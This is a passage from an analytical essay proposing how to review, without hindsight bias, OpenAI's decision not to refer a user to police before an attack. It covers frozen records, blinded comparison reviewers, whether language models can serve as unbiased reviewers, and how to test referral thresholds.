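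Everyone in the experiment knew that the patient had been harmed, so we can't tell how much of the blame was due to hindsight. But the results suggest that jurors who hear only that OpenAI's software flagged the account will judge the employees more harshly than jurors who also hear how often such flags are wrong. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from other American experiments, in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation.

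A monitor's flags are probably far less reliable than those of the radiologist's AI. In the invented year of monitoring, 99.9% of the accounts that reach human review do not belong to future attackers. Jurors need a figure like this, because otherwise a flag sounds as reliable as a diagnosis. But the figure is an average, and a detailed threat against a real person is just as alarming even if the same software also flags thriller writers. A company that has never measured its error rates shouldn't benefit from an optimistic guess about them.

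Bernstein's team later asked nearly 300 people to judge a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI flag for a brain bleed (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). About 75% found fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict what happens in real cases. The leniency may be reasonable, since reading a scan twice is more careful. But for an AI company, a second reading of a conversation is worth the effort only if it sometimes changes the decision, and a company could add one just to impress a jury.

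### Freeze the record

None of these remedies is strong enough to rely on alone, but a review can combine the better ones. It should start by collecting everything the company had when it made its decision, and nothing it learned later. This record should include the user's messages, the software's scores, the referral criteria in force at the time, the case notes, what employees wrote to each other, and the log of what each reviewer opened.

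The people who collect this material should not also judge the decision. They should follow a fixed rule, such as taking every message on the account up to the ban. If they choose the messages that seem relevant, they will choose the ones that fit the outcome they already know.

The frozen record for OpenAI's June 2025 decision would leave out the shooter's second account and her history with the police. The chats due for release on December 8 will supply only part of that record, because the judge excluded the ones about weapons and explosives, which may have worried the reviewers most. The criteria, notes and access logs are still unpublished. If the logs show that reviewers read only the flagged messages, that alone could be enough to establish carelessness.

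### Judge the rule, its application and the monitor separately

The next task is to decide whether the referral rule was reasonable, whether employees followed it, and whether the monitor gave them what they needed. Hindsight may least distort the judgment of whether employees followed the rule. Gordon describes a study of judges who ruled on police searches. Those who knew what a search had found overestimated how likely it had been to find something, but they ruled on its legality much as judges who didn't know the result did. Judges also approve searches in advance, so they may have developed rules of thumb that don't depend on the result. A clear written criterion could similarly protect reviewers of a monitor from hindsight.

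Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether employees followed the June 2025 rule, because the company has not published the rule's wording. If the rule called for a referral whenever investigators found a credible threat, and they found one, as the plaintiffs allege, management broke it. If the rule also required the threat to be imminent, critics may have to object to the rule itself.

The monitor includes the people who read the conversations. O'Leary writes that mental health and behavioral experts "now" help with difficult cases, so perhaps none did in June 2025. A dozen employees can discuss a file at length without any of them knowing much about how violence develops. If OpenAI's staff had asked for that kind of help before June and managers had refused to pay for it, that would count against the company.

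### Mix the case with others

The review then needs the judgment of people who don't know which user became a killer. An outside body can remove names, dates and earlier decisions from that user's file, mix it with similar files, and ask experienced reviewers to rate them all.

The choice of the other files matters because a conversation about gun violence would stand out among complaints about noisy neighbors but be hard to notice among detailed murder plots. A fair choice would be a random sample of accounts that OpenAI banned for violence around the same time and considered referring but didn't, and whose users are not known to have hurt anyone.

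For each file, the reviewers would write down one reason to think the user was dangerous and one reason to think the user was harmless. They would then answer two questions: did the file meet the criteria of June 2025, and would they refer this user if they could write the criteria themselves? Suppose 15 people review the June file along with 19 others. Their answers to the second question might look like one of these invented results:

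| Would refer the June user | Would refer the typical other user | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 15 | 2 of 15 | The file stood out, and OpenAI should have reported the user |
| 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | The file looked like many harmless ones |
| 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | The threshold was too high for the whole group, or these reviewers accept more false alarms than OpenAI did |

The result in the first row would be close to the strongest evidence against OpenAI that a review could find, because hindsight could not explain it. The reviewers' answers to the other question would then show whether the criteria were at fault or employees misapplied them. A narrow lead would be much weaker evidence, because the June file would have a one in 20 chance of ranking first even if it was no more alarming than the others.

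OpenAI has not announced any such test, or said how many other accounts its employees discussed as much as this one.

### Can a language model be the blinded reviewer?

A language model would cost much less than 15 experts. But if it was trained on news from 2026, that news may have included the attack, and it is hard to keep that information from affecting the model's answers.

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models American economic data as published up to a certain month and asked them to predict the direction of the market. Some prompts included the date, and in others Jia removed it along with other clues. In all six models from 2026, adding the date made predictions for crisis months, such as late 2008, gloomier relative to predictions for calm months. Four of the five models from 2025 showed the same effect, but none of the three 2024 models in which Jia could measure it did.

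Jia also attached false dates to real data. The newer models tended to rely on the false date, so they predicted trouble if it fell in a crisis, even though the data came from another period. A file labeled "British Columbia, June 2025" might similarly raise a model's estimate of the risk, whatever the user had written.

Deleting the date may not be enough. In one model, GPT-5.4-mini, other details in the prompt had a larger effect than the date. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem either. Jia cites a study in which models told to ignore everything after a certain date still performed very differently from models that lacked the knowledge.

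These results concern markets, and the effect on judgments of violent conversations could be larger or smaller. A company could avoid most of the problem by turning off web search and using a model whose training data ends well before February 10, 2026. The margin is needed because models' knowledge in Jia's tests often didn't end on the official date. It usually ended earlier, by up to eight months, but one model's ended a month later.

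The company could also test the model by adapting Jia's false dates. It would add the shooter's town and the month of the ban to harmless files and check whether the model's risk scores rise. If they do, the model is no more blind to the outcome than a person who has read the news.

### Read the reasons written at the time

After the blinded reviewers give their ratings, the people running the review can compare those ratings with what employees wrote before the attack. Gordon cites two studies in which people remembered their own earlier predictions more accurately when they could see notes they had made at the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notes also help people judge someone else's decision, but they probably do, because they record the doubts and competing explanations that people forget once they know the outcome.

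The notes are most useful if they contain more than the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves the use of an advanced AI system should first write down why they believe they understand the decision well enough, what they don't understand, and whether those gaps matter. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested whether it reveals how well a real decision-maker understands a decision.

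Writing a full statement of this kind for every flagged conversation would be impractical. But when a dozen people discuss whether to call the police, one of them could spend ten minutes recording a rough estimate of the risk, the main reason for the decision, what the group couldn't find out, and what would change the decision.

The public does not know whether anyone at OpenAI did this in June 2025. A note reading "probably fiction, no real people named, similar to several others this month" would help the company's case if the file supported it. A note about bad publicity would badly hurt that case, because OpenAI's chief strategy officer has denied that public relations played any part. Having no written explanation would also be a fault, one that OpenAI could have corrected on any day before the attack.

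### Open the outcome

The reviewers should study the attack itself only after judging whether the decision was reasonable. They can then use the outcome to look for faults that nobody had thought to check for. For each fault, they should ask whether it existed before the attack, whether the company could have discovered it then, and how often it had been present without causing harm. Writing down two ways events could have gone differently would help here too.

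One known fault is that the shooter got around her ban. We don't yet know how often other banned users had done so before her. If OpenAI's own figures from 2025 show that it happened often, that would count against the company.

O'Leary also promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. If OpenAI had none in June 2025, employees who wanted to report the account may not have known whom to call. The review should find out whether this discouraged them, and whether anyone had complained earlier about the lack of contacts.

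OpenAI could not have known about the fire or the confiscated guns in the police history, so it can't be faulted for not considering them. But it could have known that police often hold information about a user that a chatbot company lacks. That is a reason to refer some uncertain cases to them, and it was just as good a reason before the attack. If employees made this argument in June and managers never answered it, the company's reasoning was poor even if its conclusion was defensible.

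### Test any new threshold on everyone

A review may well conclude that the threshold should be lower. Before lowering it, the company should test the new threshold on all the accounts it has flagged over a year or more and count the additional referrals.

OpenAI has not published how many accounts its looser criteria add. If they add only a few dozen a year, most of them alarming, OpenAI could have had a better policy in June 2025 with very little downside. If they add thousands of accounts much like the shooter's, the old threshold is easier to defend and the new one may be a mistake.

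Companies should also use this procedure when there has been no tragedy. Gordon points out that organizations have many more near misses than accidents, and that studying near misses keeps a single dramatic event from having too much influence. An AI company could review cases in which a dismissed user was later arrested with a weapon, along with randomly chosen ordinary dismissals. Blinded reviewers who regularly receive such batches would also have less reason to assume one of the files belongs to a killer.

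### What if everyone knows the ending?

Gordon concedes that nobody can hide the outcome of a famous event. Most Canadians who read the shooter's file would recognize it, and once her chats are public, reviewers elsewhere may recognize it too.

The outside body could recruit reviewers in other countries who have not followed the case. It could also change identifying details in the file, as Israeli trainers do with the intelligence reports from 1973. Afterwards it could ask the reviewers which files they recognized and discard their ratings of those files. The main danger is that the changes remove whatever made the file alarming. To check for this, the outside body could disguise some of the other files and see whether reviewers rate the disguised versions differently from the originals.

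If the disguise fails, the reviewers can leave out the shooter's file and rate the other 19. They could not then say whether her file stood out. But if they would have referred most of those 19, OpenAI's threshold was too high by their standards.

Some inquiries must judge a famous event directly. The Winograd Commission, which investigated Israel's conduct of the 2006 war in Lebanon, tried to allow for hindsight by withholding judgment "where the fault was not clear and evident from the facts". Gordon thinks sincere leniency of this kind probably affects the final judgment. But nobody knows how large the bias is in a given case, so a lenient inquiry can just as easily excuse real negligence.

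### What if the company controls the record?

The company holds nearly all the records a review needs. It could hand over only the files that favor it, or fill the comparison group with its most frightening files to make the killer's file look ordinary. A court or regulator should therefore order the company to preserve the whole record, and an outsider should draw the sample. The families' lawyers and the company could agree on the sampling rule before either side knows which files the rule will select.

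Companies may respond by writing less down, since a frank note can become evidence in a lawsuit. A regulator could require written reasons whenever employees seriously consider calling the police and decide against it, and could penalize a company for a missing note even if the user never hurt anyone. Some employees would write bland notes to protect themselves, but even a bland, dated note makes it harder to invent a better reason later.

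### What are the families owed?

Parents whose children died want to know whether someone could have saved them. A review that starts by mixing the killer's file with 19 others may seem cold to these parents, or seem like a way to avoid their question.

But the procedure only withholds the outcome from the reviewers until they have judged the decision. After that, they owe the families a public answer about this case, including what police might have done with a report. A finding of fault would also be worth more to the families, because OpenAI could not dismiss it as hindsight. If the reviewers find the decision reasonable, the families may still disagree, and they should be able to see the evidence and challenge it.

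The families do not have to wait for the review to get financial help. Gordon describes no-fault systems, which compensate injured people without proof of negligence. Payment comes sooner, and nobody has to judge the decision in hindsight. The disadvantage is that a careless company can escape blame, so a no-fault fund should pay the families while the review continues rather than replace the review.
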